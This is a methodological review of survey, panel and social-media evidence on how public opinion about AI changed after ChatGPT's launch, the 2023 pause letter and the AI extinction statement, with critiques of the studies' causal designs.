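Shorter gaps between samples would exclude more of the other events, but would also leave less time for news of ChatGPT to spread. *ChatGPT, how many people already know you?* (2023), a release from a German project that tracks opinion on AI, reports that between 25% and 30% of Germans knew of ChatGPT two months after the launch. By March the figure was 46%, according to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In the Swiss survey that summer it was 96%, but by then GPT-4 and the pause letter had also come out. A poll in January 2023 would have preceded both, but if other countries resembled Germany, most respondents would not have heard of ChatGPT.

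Nobody in Switzerland had heard of ChatGPT in early 2022, and 96% had after the launch, so the effect on the whole population is almost the same as the effect per exposed person. If ChatGPT caused the entire Swiss rise, the effect per exposed person would be 6.2 / 0.96 = 6.5 points. But such wide awareness leaves no usable unexposed group for a difference-in-differences. Only 54 of the 1,488 respondents had never heard of ChatGPT, and people who missed such a widely discussed product are unlikely to resemble the rest.

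Splitting the sample by whether people had tried ChatGPT gives more even groups, since 45% had done so by then. But people who already liked AI were presumably quicker to try it, so comparing users with non-users in 2023 would mix the effect of using a chatbot with the attitudes that led people to use it. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can begin to separate the two.

It's also unclear how much people felt they had learned. Morning Consult (2023) found that 47% of American adults said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021, while the share who had never heard of it was 12%, up one point. Pauketat and colleagues, however, found a significant rise in how often people reported coming across stories about AI. People may have heard more about AI without feeling that they understood it better, so we can't assume that a famous event changed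 every measure of public opinion.

A series with many closely spaced waves would help more than larger samples. *Support for AI Development* (2024) argues this because earlier studies measured opinion once a year or only once, so they had no comparable data from before, during and after an event. The paper introduces an automated survey that asks Americans the same question every day. It replaces a weekly version in which average support for developing AI never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks. If a daily survey on perceived threat had been running in 2022, researchers could have checked whether worry began to rise in December, as people first tried ChatGPT, or only in late March, when the pause letter was in the news.

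## The launch of ChatGPT: following the same people over time

Because a panel survey follows the same people over time, researchers can link a change in someone's opinion to what that person has read or used. The two most useful panels for studying ChatGPT's launch are Dutch and Danish, though neither included questions about human extinction. Researchers began asking the Dutch panel about ChatGPT two months after the launch, and they asked the Danish panel about AI in healthcare both before and after it.

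### What asking twice removes

Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how good AI is for society. The rating that person i gives at time t can be written as

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + b·xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where aᵢ stands for everything about the person that stays the same, such as temperament and schooling, and mₜ for whatever moves everybody equally. The term xᵢₜ is 1 if the person has used ChatGPT by then and 0 if not, b is the effect of using it, and eᵢₜ is noise. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives

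yᵢ₂ − yᵢ₁ = (m₂ − m₁) + b(xᵢ₂ − xᵢ₁) + (eᵢ₂ − eᵢ₁).

The term aᵢ has dropped out. Suppose a programmer rates AI at 6.0 before the launch and 6.5 after trying ChatGPT, while a neighbour who never tries it goes from 3.0 to 3.2. Comparing only their later ratings suggests an effect of 3.3 points, but 3.0 points of that gap existed before the launch. Comparing their changes, 0.5 and 0.2, gives an effect of 0.3. This is a difference-in-differences estimate in which each person's earlier rating is their baseline.

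Subtraction removes only what stays constant over time, so the comparison still depends on parallel trends. It fails if the programmer would have warmed to AI faster than the neighbour even without ChatGPT.

Following the same people over time also doesn't prevent some of them from dropping out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) follows museum staff interviewed about AI from 2023 onwards. Four of the original 23 had left by 2026, including the only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. Resistance may therefore have seemed to soften partly because that person had left. The paper also warns of panel conditioning.

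### News coverage and Dutch opinion

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) combined a panel survey with an analysis of what the respondents' usual news outlets had published. They recruited 2,216 Dutch adults for the first wave, with quotas for gender, age, education and region. They began asking about ChatGPT in the second wave, in January and February 2023, when 1,212 respondents remained after quality checks. By the fifth wave, in September and October, 750 remained.

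The researchers calculated an exposure score instead of relying on people's memories of seeing news about ChatGPT. In the first wave, respondents reported how many days a week they used each newspaper and news site. The researchers then counted the articles that mentioned ChatGPT in 17 print and online outlets during the four weeks before each later wave. For each person and wave,

amount of exposure = ln Σ (days per week the person uses an outlet × that outlet's articles on ChatGPT),

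where Σ means adding up over all the outlets and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. Take someone who reads a newspaper six days a week and checks a news site on two. If the newspaper ran 10 articles on ChatGPT and the site ran 20, the sum is 6 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 100, and the score is ln 100 = 4.6. The average in the January wave was 3.9.

A second score accounted for tone. Software translated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classed it as positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone is its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The researchers multiplied each outlet's contribution by its average tone, then added the results. If the newspaper in the example had a tone of −0.2 and the site a tone of +0.1, the reader's score would be 60 × (−0.2) + 40 × 0.1 = −8, meaning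 mildly negative coverage overall.

News exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45% of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would learn of it by the next wave, compared with 54% of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above). Education mattered more, since having a high rather than a medium level of education raised the odds of learning about ChatGPT about 2.5 times, compared with about 1.4 times for high rather than low news exposure.

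These were the averages in each wave. The researchers put the two opinion questions only to people who had heard of ChatGPT.

| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society, from none (1) to large (7) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Will make society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The awareness figures are probably too high for the Dutch population. The January figure is about twice the share of Germans who knew of ChatGPT around that time. Dubèl and colleagues note that online panels may attract people who are open to technology, and that asking about ChatGPT may have made respondents aware of it. They also removed anyone who said in one wave that they had heard of ChatGPT and in a later wave that they had not, so awareness among the remaining respondents could not fall.

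Exposure had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. The researchers predicted each person's answer from their previous answer, their background and the recent coverage in their outlets. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to negative coverage went with a change of −0.01 standard deviations (standard error 0.04) in whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.07, so the data are hard to reconcile with an effect much larger than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The coefficient for exposure to positive coverage was 0.04 (standard error 0.03). Exposure was also not significantly related to how large an effect people expected ChatGPT to have.

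This null result doesn't rule out an effect. The exposure score is rough, since someone who opens a newspaper daily may skip every article about chatbots, and errors of this kind usually shrink an estimate towards zero. The score did predict awareness, so it isn't pure noise, but the tone score adds errors from translation and classification. Better measurement also wouldn't change the fact that the method compares readers of different outlets. If all the outlets had covered ChatGPT in much the same way and made all their readers slightly more worried, the comparison would have missed it.

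### The moral panic that did not happen

Sociologists use "moral panic" for a period when public concern about something grows quickly, people become hostile to its supposed cause, and most of them share an exaggerated view of the threat. Theories of moral panic usually say that the news media play a large part in starting one. Dubèl and colleagues therefore predicted that news coverage and public opinion would both become more negative about ChatGPT during 2023, and that both would point to a growing influence on society.

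The results did not support the hypothesis. The number of articles rose and then declined. Their average tone showed no trend, although the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. The public was almost exactly as pessimistic in the autumn as in January, at slightly below the middle of the scale.

The researchers report that people came to expect a smaller influence from ChatGPT and became slightly more positive about it, but the averages in the table suggest a different pattern. Expected influence rose between the first two ChatGPT waves and then stayed level. Because the model predicts each answer from the one before, an early rise followed by a plateau produces a downward slope, even though the final average is higher than the first. The upward slope for sentiment likewise seems to reflect a dip in March and April and a recovery by summer.

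The dip of 0.26 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since treating the two waves as separate samples gives a standard error of about 0.07. Some of it could come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and were answering the question for the first time. They made up about 22% of those who answered in the spring. If everyone else had kept the January average, these newcomers would have needed to average about 2.4, more than a point lower, to produce the whole dip. Some people who already knew of ChatGPT probably became more pessimistic, at least for a while. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out that March, so the launch of ChatGPT is not the obvious cause.

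The panel can rule out a lasting rise in pessimism between January and October 2023, but not a rise in the first weeks after the launch, because it has no earlier answers for comparison. Since no panic occurred, it also can't test whether the media drive panics. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic may still come if effects on children become more visible, because earlier panics about technology often concerned the young.

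### Danish views of AI in healthcare

Unlike the Dutch study, *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) has an answer from each person from before ChatGPT existed. In the spring of 2022 and again in 2024, the same 5,899 people in central Denmark said whether they thought the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. The question doesn't measure opinion about AI risk in general, because a person may welcome software that reads X-rays and still fear what more powerful systems could do.

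In 2024 the respondents also reported whether they had used ChatGPT. "Users" here means the 1,195 who had, although only 155 of them used it often.

| Answer | All, 2022 | All, 2024 | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 40.4% | 34.6% | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits equal risks | 18.4% | 19.2% | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
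| Risks outweigh benefits | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 37.9% | 39.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

The sample as a whole became more cautious. The share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from a low base. The published counts follow the same people over time. Of those who saw mainly benefits in 2022, 999 had changed their answer by 2024, while 659 others had switched to seeing mainly benefits. The panel formula gives the fall a standard error of 0.7 points and an interval of about 4 to 7 points.

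Changes in the questionnaire could explain part of the drift. The questions before this one differed between 2022 and 2024. The 2024 version offered two "don't know" options, which the researchers merged, and the 2022 version recorded people who had never heard of AI as "don't know" without asking them the question. The sample is also unusual. Its average age was 65, about half of its members had diabetes, and it contains fewer than 7% of the people originally invited to the survey programme. The main statistical models use weights to correct only for age, sex, education and diabetes.

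### Did using ChatGPT change their minds?

Isaksen and colleagues had expected ChatGPT to matter most to the large group who were unsure in 2022. By 2024, 29% of the ChatGPT users in this group saw mainly benefits, compared with 14% of the non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had 3.2 times the odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure (interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who already saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users. The researchers conclude that exposure to ChatGPT lessened the general decline in perceived benefits.

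But the table shows no such reduction. The share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points among both users and non-users. The difference-in-differences is zero to one decimal place, with an interval of about 3.4 points on either side. The odds of choosing "benefits" also fell by similar proportions, 21% among users and 23% among non-users.

The two results come from the same people but differ greatly because the first compares users and non-users who gave the same answer in 2022, while the second compares the change in each group as a whole. Users who saw benefits in 2022 were less likely to stop seeing them than non-users who had seen them, but a far larger share of users saw benefits to begin with, so more of them could stop. Statisticians call this kind of conflict Lord's paradox, and more data of the same kind would not resolve it. The resolution depends on which comparison better represents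 what users would have thought without ChatGPT.

Comparing people with the same first answer may not make users and non-users comparable, because two people who both answer "don't know" can lean different ways. Future users were much more positive about AI in 2022, before any of them could have tried ChatGPT, so an unsure future user may have been inclined to be positive but hesitated that day. Suppose that 40% of the unsure people in each group answered afresh in 2024, with the same probability of choosing "benefits" as their whole group had in 2022. Then 25% of the users and 14% of the non-users would have moved to "benefits" even if ChatGPT had no effect. The actual figures were 29% and 14%. The researchers adjusted for education and age, which removes some of this problem, but they had no measure of interest in technology or of what people had read about AI.

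Comparing whole groups also has a weakness, because it relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Users were five years younger on average, and 54% of them had more than 15 years of education, against 35% of non-users. Perhaps people like them would have turned more sharply against AI in healthcare if they hadn't tried a chatbot. There was only one wave before the launch, so nobody can check whether the two groups' opinions were already diverging.

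The estimated effect of using ChatGPT depends heavily on the method. If ChatGPT caused both gaps above in full, among people who were unsure and people who saw benefits, it raised the share of users seeing mainly benefits by about 14 points. The difference-in-differences estimate is zero. Only a fifth of the sample had used ChatGPT, so even a 14-point effect on users would raise the share in the population by about 3 points, about half the size of the overall fall.

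The finding that use reduces uncertainty is more secure because both methods support it. "Don't know" answers fell by 1.8 points among users and rose by 2.3 among non-users. In the unadjusted figures, users moved more than non-users towards "benefits equal risks" (by 2.7 points) and "risks outweigh benefits" (by 1.4), so their extra certainty did not come with more enthusiasm.

### Twitter users before and after they first mentioned generative AI

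Two waves two years apart can't show what happens in the weeks after someone discovers a new tool. For that, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, turned to old tweets. They sampled 3,000 users who had mentioned a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, 100 from each of 30 occupations. They then collected those users' tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from the 60 days before and after each user's first mention, and fitted the model

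V = α₀ + β₀d + αi + βid + ε.

Here V is either the number of users tweeting about AI on a given day or their average sentiment, d is the number of days since the first mention, and i is 0 before that mention and 1 after. The coefficient α measures a sudden jump in V at the first mention, and β measures a change in its slope afterwards.

The number of users tweeting about AI jumped, but their average sentiment did not change. Of the 30 occupations analysed separately, three became significantly more positive: illustrators, content creators and data scientists. This is weak evidence, because with 30 independent tests and no real effects, three or more would come out significant about one time in five. The result for illustrators is also odd, since the same study found them to be by far the most negative occupation in tweets about generative AI, mainly because companies had trained image generators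 on artists' work without consent.

This is a weaker natural experiment than the launch itself, since users choose when to mention a tool and may do so because their opinion has just changed. It also follows the same accounts, but the average for a given day includes only the users who posted with one of the hashtags that day. A person who never tweeted about AI before trying ChatGPT enters the data only afterwards.

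The sample leaves out anyone who wasn't on Twitter, anyone who used it without ever mentioning generative AI, people who tweeted about generative AI only in other languages, and people whose profile didn't name one of the 30 occupations. A retired person who heard about ChatGPT on the news and felt uneasy would almost certainly not appear. The people who do appear are unusually keen to talk about technology, and some are trying to sell it. In a wider sample of tweets with the same hashtags, Miyazaki and colleagues traced a rise in positive sentiment in early 2023 mainly to posts about cryptocurrency.

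Their finding that individual users' sentiment stayed level fits Rauchfleisch and colleagues' conclusion that Twitter's conversation about ChatGPT became less positive because sceptics joined it. But Rauchfleisch and colleagues inferred this from latecomers being less positive, and did not measure how each user's views changed. They also classified opinions of ChatGPT, whereas the other study classified the tone of tweets about AI in general.

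### Hearing about AI and using it

The panels suggest that hearing about ChatGPT in the news and using it affect different things. News coverage makes people aware of it, and using it seems to make them readier to give a definite opinion. The evidence that news about AI frightens people, or that using it reassures them, is weak. In the Netherlands, people with more exposure to negative coverage did not become measurably more pessimistic. In Denmark, whether ChatGPT made its users more favourable depends on which comparison one accepts.

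Studies of chatbot use also suggest that a single scale from negative to positive can hide changes in attitude. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions and came to see it as more competent and useful, whichever version they had. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people twice, more than a year apart. They reported growing dependence on AI, but both their positive and their negative attitudes towards AI in general weakened. On a question like the Dutch one about AI making society better or worse, those two declines could cancel out and look like no change.

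People who find a chatbot useful don't necessarily think AI is safe. Someone who watches ChatGPT write a competent legal letter may conclude that AI will help people who can't afford a lawyer, that it will put lawyers out of work, or that systems built a few years from now could be dangerous. The same experience could make AI seem both more beneficial and more risky. None of these studies measured belief in extinction risk or support for regulation, so they can't show whether using a chatbot changes either.

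People's opinions of AI may also affect whether they use it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) examines whether perceived risks help explain differences between British men and women in using generative AI. In the Danish survey, the share who saw mainly benefits already differed by 26 percentage points between future users and non-users in 2022. Without the 2022 answers, the similar gap in 2024 would have looked like a very large effect of using ChatGPT.

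The existing data could separate the effect of hearing about ChatGPT from the effect of using it better than the published analyses do. Both surveys offered nearly the same four answers: never heard of ChatGPT, heard of it but not tried it, tried it, and use it often or regularly. Dubèl and colleagues merged the last three because they were studying awareness, while Isaksen and colleagues merged the first two because they were studying use. In the Danish sample, 1,223 people had never heard of ChatGPT by 2024, about 3,480 had heard of it without trying it, and 1,195 had tried it. Comparing the changes in the first two groups would estimate the effect of hearing about ChatGPT, and comparing the second and third would estimate the effect of using it, although people would still have sorted themselves into the groups.

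Researchers could not easily collect such data again. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* cites a finding that three in five American adults used AI tools for health in 2025. *Tailored to you* cites surveys showing that about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults now use AI daily. Most members of a panel that began today would already have used a chatbot before their first survey.

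## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

In the spring of 2023, researchers and executives twice told the public directly that AI was dangerous, whereas ChatGPT was a product from which people could draw their own conclusions. If events can change what people believe about AI risk, these two warnings are the first place to look for evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in late March. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside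 dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Only the letter proposed a policy, so one would expect it to affect support for a pause and the statement to affect beliefs about extinction.

It is unclear how many people heard of either warning. An American survey that summer asked respondents whether they had heard of 13 AI companies, systems and terms, but did not ask about the letter or the statement. The indirect evidence is weak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, though from a very low base. The British government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found wide recognition of existential risks and attributes it to their greater visibility in the preceding months, but this explanation is a guess. Without knowing what share of people heard of a warning, researchers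 cannot convert its effect on the whole population into an effect per person who heard of it.

### Support for a pause

Pollsters had little reason to ask about a pause before the letter, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The later figures depend heavily on the question. On 3 April, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in a poll that Anthis and colleagues cite. In a second April poll, by YouGov, support was between 58% and 61%, depending on the wording. On 14 April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates from this survey that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

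An 18-point fall in eleven days would be extraordinary if people had changed their minds, but the question wording also differed. Elsey and Moss deliberately made their question more neutral. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version gave the number as more than 1,000. They also added an opposing view from other technology leaders.

Two polls about regulation come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% opposed it. In April, Elsey and Moss used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The 15-point rise is more than seven standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it.

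But both polls also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. The share expecting more good was 9% in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. If both differences were real changes in opinion, Americans became far more optimistic about AI and far more supportive of regulating it within three months. It's more likely that the two polls reached different kinds of people and described AI differently. Monmouth's questionnaire mentioned computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm. The rise in support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that the letter had an effect.

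The Dutch panel's brief dip in opinion of ChatGPT that spring is no clearer, since it coincided with GPT-4 as well as the letter.

### The same pollster in April and June

Rethink Priorities ran another poll on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement, with 2,407 respondents. It recruited both samples through Prolific and adjusted them to the American population with the same kind of statistical model, so a change of pollster can't explain a difference between the two polls' results. Only one of the published questions appeared in both polls.

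| Subject | 14 April | 2–3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 51% support, 25% oppose | no published question |
| Regulation by a federal agency | 70% yes, 21% no | no published question |
| Human extinction caused by AI | at least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years | median probability of 15% by 2100 |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 29% at least "a fair amount" | 32% at least "a fair amount" |
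| Extinction statement | not yet published | 59% agree, 26% disagree |

The April figure for daily worry is 28% in the April report and 29% in the June one, probably because of rounding or a small change in the model. Taking 29%, worry rose by 3 points. For simple random samples the standard error would be

√[ 0.29 × 0.71/2,444 + 0.32 × 0.68/2,407 ] = 1.3 points,

which gives an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 points. If adjusting the samples to match the population raised the variance by half, the interval would run from just below zero to about 6 points.

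Rethink Priorities also compared the full range of answers. A randomly chosen American polled in early June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one polled in mid-April, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. If worry follows a bell curve, this is a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range includes no change and a very small fall. The polls therefore rule out a large immediate rise in everyday worry, but not a small one. Any rise also can't be credited to the statement alone, because there were other warnings in the seven weeks between the polls. At the start of May, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

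Comparing the April and June extinction questions directly would misleadingly suggest that disbelief had collapsed. In April, when the question offered verbal categories, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when the question asked for a percentage, only 13% put the probability at exactly zero. The most common answer in June was around 1%, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% might easily have chosen "not at all likely" in April. The time horizon also changed, from 10 or 50 years to the year 2100.

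### What 59% agreement measures

The 59% is the best-known result of the June poll, and it's easy to take it as a sign that the statement persuaded people. Its effect on agreement would be

effect = 59% − the share who would have agreed on 2 June had nobody published it.

The poll found 59% agreement after the publicity, but it didn't measure what agreement would have been without it. If 55% would have agreed anyway, the publicity raised agreement by 4 points, and if 62% would have, it lowered agreement by 3. Respondents who had never heard of the statement read it in the questionnaire, so their answers show how people react to the statement when they first read it, but not how the news coverage affected opinion.

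The Center for AI Safety could have collected the missing baseline by testing its one-sentence extinction statement on a sample of the public a few days before publication. Most shocks surprise pollsters, but the Center knew the date of this one in advance.

People can also agree with the statement without worrying much about AI or thinking extinction is likely. In June, 68% of Americans worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. In April, only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

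Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents what they thought of the statement and why. It then sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could mention more than one.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
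| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many in the first group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent thought AI was worth considering as a risk, but not to that extreme. The news could have made such a person more worried about AI without making them agree with the statement, because their answer partly depends on how they rank AI against other dangers. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%), and climate change came up often.

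Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed, or about 7% of everyone asked, explicitly denied that AI would cause extinction. The true share of sceptics is probably higher, since the researchers counted only what people wrote. Someone who wrote that pandemics are more serious may also have thought extinction from AI impossible. The sample was unweighted, and people's stated reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards.

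### Extinction questions on either side of 30 May

A few polls repeated a question about extinction. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April about the possibility that AI will end the human race. YouGov asked 1,989 people the same question on 20 November. In between, the Sentience Institute included it in a supplement to its AIMS survey, with 1,099 respondents. In Britain, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

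| Question | Before the statement | After it | Change in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (US, two different survey organisations) | 46% in April 2023 | 51.5% in summer 2023 | +5.5 | 2 to 9 |
| The same question (US, YouGov both times) | 46% in April 2023 | 43% in November 2023 | −3 | −5 to −1 |
| AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (Britain) | 7% in early 2022 | 17% just after the statement | +10 | 8 to 12 |

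The intervals treat the polls as simple random samples, so they are somewhat too narrow. None of the three comparisons isolates the statement.

The rise to 51.5% in the first row coincides with a change of survey organisation. The Sentience Institute recruited through several other online panels, and its questionnaire contained many items about AI safety, including whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. A respondent who had just considered that might express more concern. YouGov changed the order of the surrounding questions in its second April poll and found nearly the same level of concern as in the first, which offers some reassurance about their effect. Support for a six-month pause was also almost identical in YouGov's first poll and the supplement (69% and 69.1%), so the supplement's respondents were not more cautious about everything. Either the extinction statement or the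 questionnaire's own mention of extinction might explain why concern about extinction rose while support for a pause stayed level.

The same pollster asked the same question in November, but this was almost six months after the statement and in the middle of the crisis over OpenAI's leadership. A brief rise in concern in June could have disappeared by then, but a large and lasting rise is harder to reconcile with a November figure lower than April's, unless something else was reducing concern at the same time.

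The British change is by far the largest, and the second poll was very well timed. Field, in *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency*, gives what appear to be its fieldwork dates, 31 May and 1 June, and reports 2,076 respondents. The extinction statement had by then been public for only a day or two. But the earlier poll was about sixteen months older. YouGov (2022) questioned 1,747 people about extinction from 21 to 23 January 2022, in what was probably the survey it later used as a baseline. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out between the two polls.

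YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes the rise as sudden after six years of tracking. Its earlier figures, 5% for 2016 and 7% for early 2022, suggest that most of the change came after early 2022, but they can't show whether it came in December 2022, in March or on 30 May. The share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points over the same interval, to 64%. The share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed around 10%, so Britons had apparently become more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction without thinking extinction any nearer.

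### The AIMS supplement as an unexpected-event study

The AIMS supplement may provide better evidence than any of these comparisons. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, give its dates as May to July 2023. If those dates are right, some people answered the same survey questions before the extinction statement and others afterwards. Besides the YouGov items, the supplement included questions on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, whether AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, and whether respondents supported bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centres needed to train it.

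Researchers could therefore use the unexpected-event design, leaving out anyone who answered on 30 May. Pauketat and colleagues have made the data, the raw files and the analysis code public. They do not mention interview dates in their description of the files, though online survey software normally records them.

The Sentience Institute's accounts differ on the dates of the supplement. One summary places it in June and July, which would mean that nobody answered before the extinction statement and the comparison is impossible. If interviewing ran evenly from 1 May to 31 July, about a third of respondents would have answered before the statement. If it started in the last week of May, only a few would have.

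How small an effect could the comparison find? With the usual 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable difference is

2.8 × s × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

where s is the standard deviation of the answers, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people who answered before and after. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report a mean of 3.86 and a standard deviation of 2.03 for agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, on a scale from 1 to 7. The formula then gives these figures, with the last column for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly:

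| Share who answered before 30 May | People before | Detectable change on the 7-point scale | Detectable change in a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 550 | 0.34 | 8 points |
| 25% | about 275 | 0.40 | 10 points |
| 10% | about 110 | 0.57 | 14 points |

Even with an evenly split sample, the supplement would reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, and 8 points is as large as the biggest rise in perceived threat that the main AIMS survey recorded between 2021 and 2023. If the statement reached 40% of Americans and moved each of them by 10 points, the population effect would be 4 points, which the supplement would probably miss. A null result would therefore rule out little besides a dramatic effect.

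The groups might also differ for reasons unrelated to the statement. The Sentience Institute drew respondents from several panel companies and matched the sample to the census. If one company supplied most of the early respondents and another supplied most of the later ones, the comparison would partly be between companies. Online surveys also tend to fill the easy quotas first, so the later respondents tend to be people who are harder to recruit. Correcting for these differences would reduce the usable sample further.

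Comparing opinion over a long period means that other news could also affect the results. Hinton's warnings and a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive came in May, and smoke from Canadian wildfires covered much of the eastern United States in early June. One respondent in Rethink Priorities' follow-up gave air quality and an earth "literally being on fire" as reasons not to prioritise AI. Restricting the comparison to ten days either side of 30 May would exclude much of this news, but might leave too few respondents to draw any conclusions.

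The supplement does include questions that are useful as checks. A warning about AI should not affect answers about the moral importance of animals, so a difference there would suggest that the two groups already differed. The questions on the environment are less suitable because of the smoke. Researchers could also run the same comparison at a date when nothing in particular happened, such as 20 June, to see how large a difference appears. They should name their main outcome before looking at the data, because with 111 questions and a 5% threshold, five or six would be expected to differ significantly by chance.

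Neither the original report nor Bullock and colleagues separate answers given before 30 May from those given after. Bullock and colleagues analyse all 1,099 respondents together and find that those who see more risk also favour more restrictions. This finding compares different people and does not show whether opinion changed over time.

Support for banning sentient AI was 61.5% in the main AIMS wave of that spring and 69% in the supplement. However, the researchers placed the question among items about morality in the main wave and among items about risk and safety in the supplement, partly to study the effect of that framing. Any change in opinion between the two surveys therefore can't be separated from the framing effect. If all of the supplement's interviews turn out to be from June and July, researchers could still check whether concern declined over those weeks, as it might if the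 statement had caused a short-lived rise.

### Did the extinction message fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues work on communicating AI risk and want the public to press governments for regulation. They argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced neither growing concern nor a mass movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

Part of their evidence comes from Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction" outside a peak in late May 2023, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little visible effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They also cite polls in which a steady share of about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and others in which AI ranks low among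 society's problems.

They also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and chose the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about existential risk lowest. The results were similar across most demographic groups, although existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

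The test is decent evidence about which message to put on a petition. But it measures preference among messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Participants predicted their own behaviour, and the test did not measure whether reading a message changed anyone's belief about extinction. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health, so the wording of the extinction messages may matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages, that search data are volatile, and that their psychological explanations, such as people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, come from research on other subjects.

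The evidence on the extinction statement itself is weaker. Searches measure curiosity, and someone who becomes worried after reading a headline may not search for anything. The only clear change in the search data is a rise when the statement came out. Concern stayed at 60% in later polls, but those polls can't show whether it was lower before 30 May 2023. Concluding that the statement changed nobody's mind would require the same pollster to have asked the same question a few days before and after it, and none of the polls above provides that comparison.

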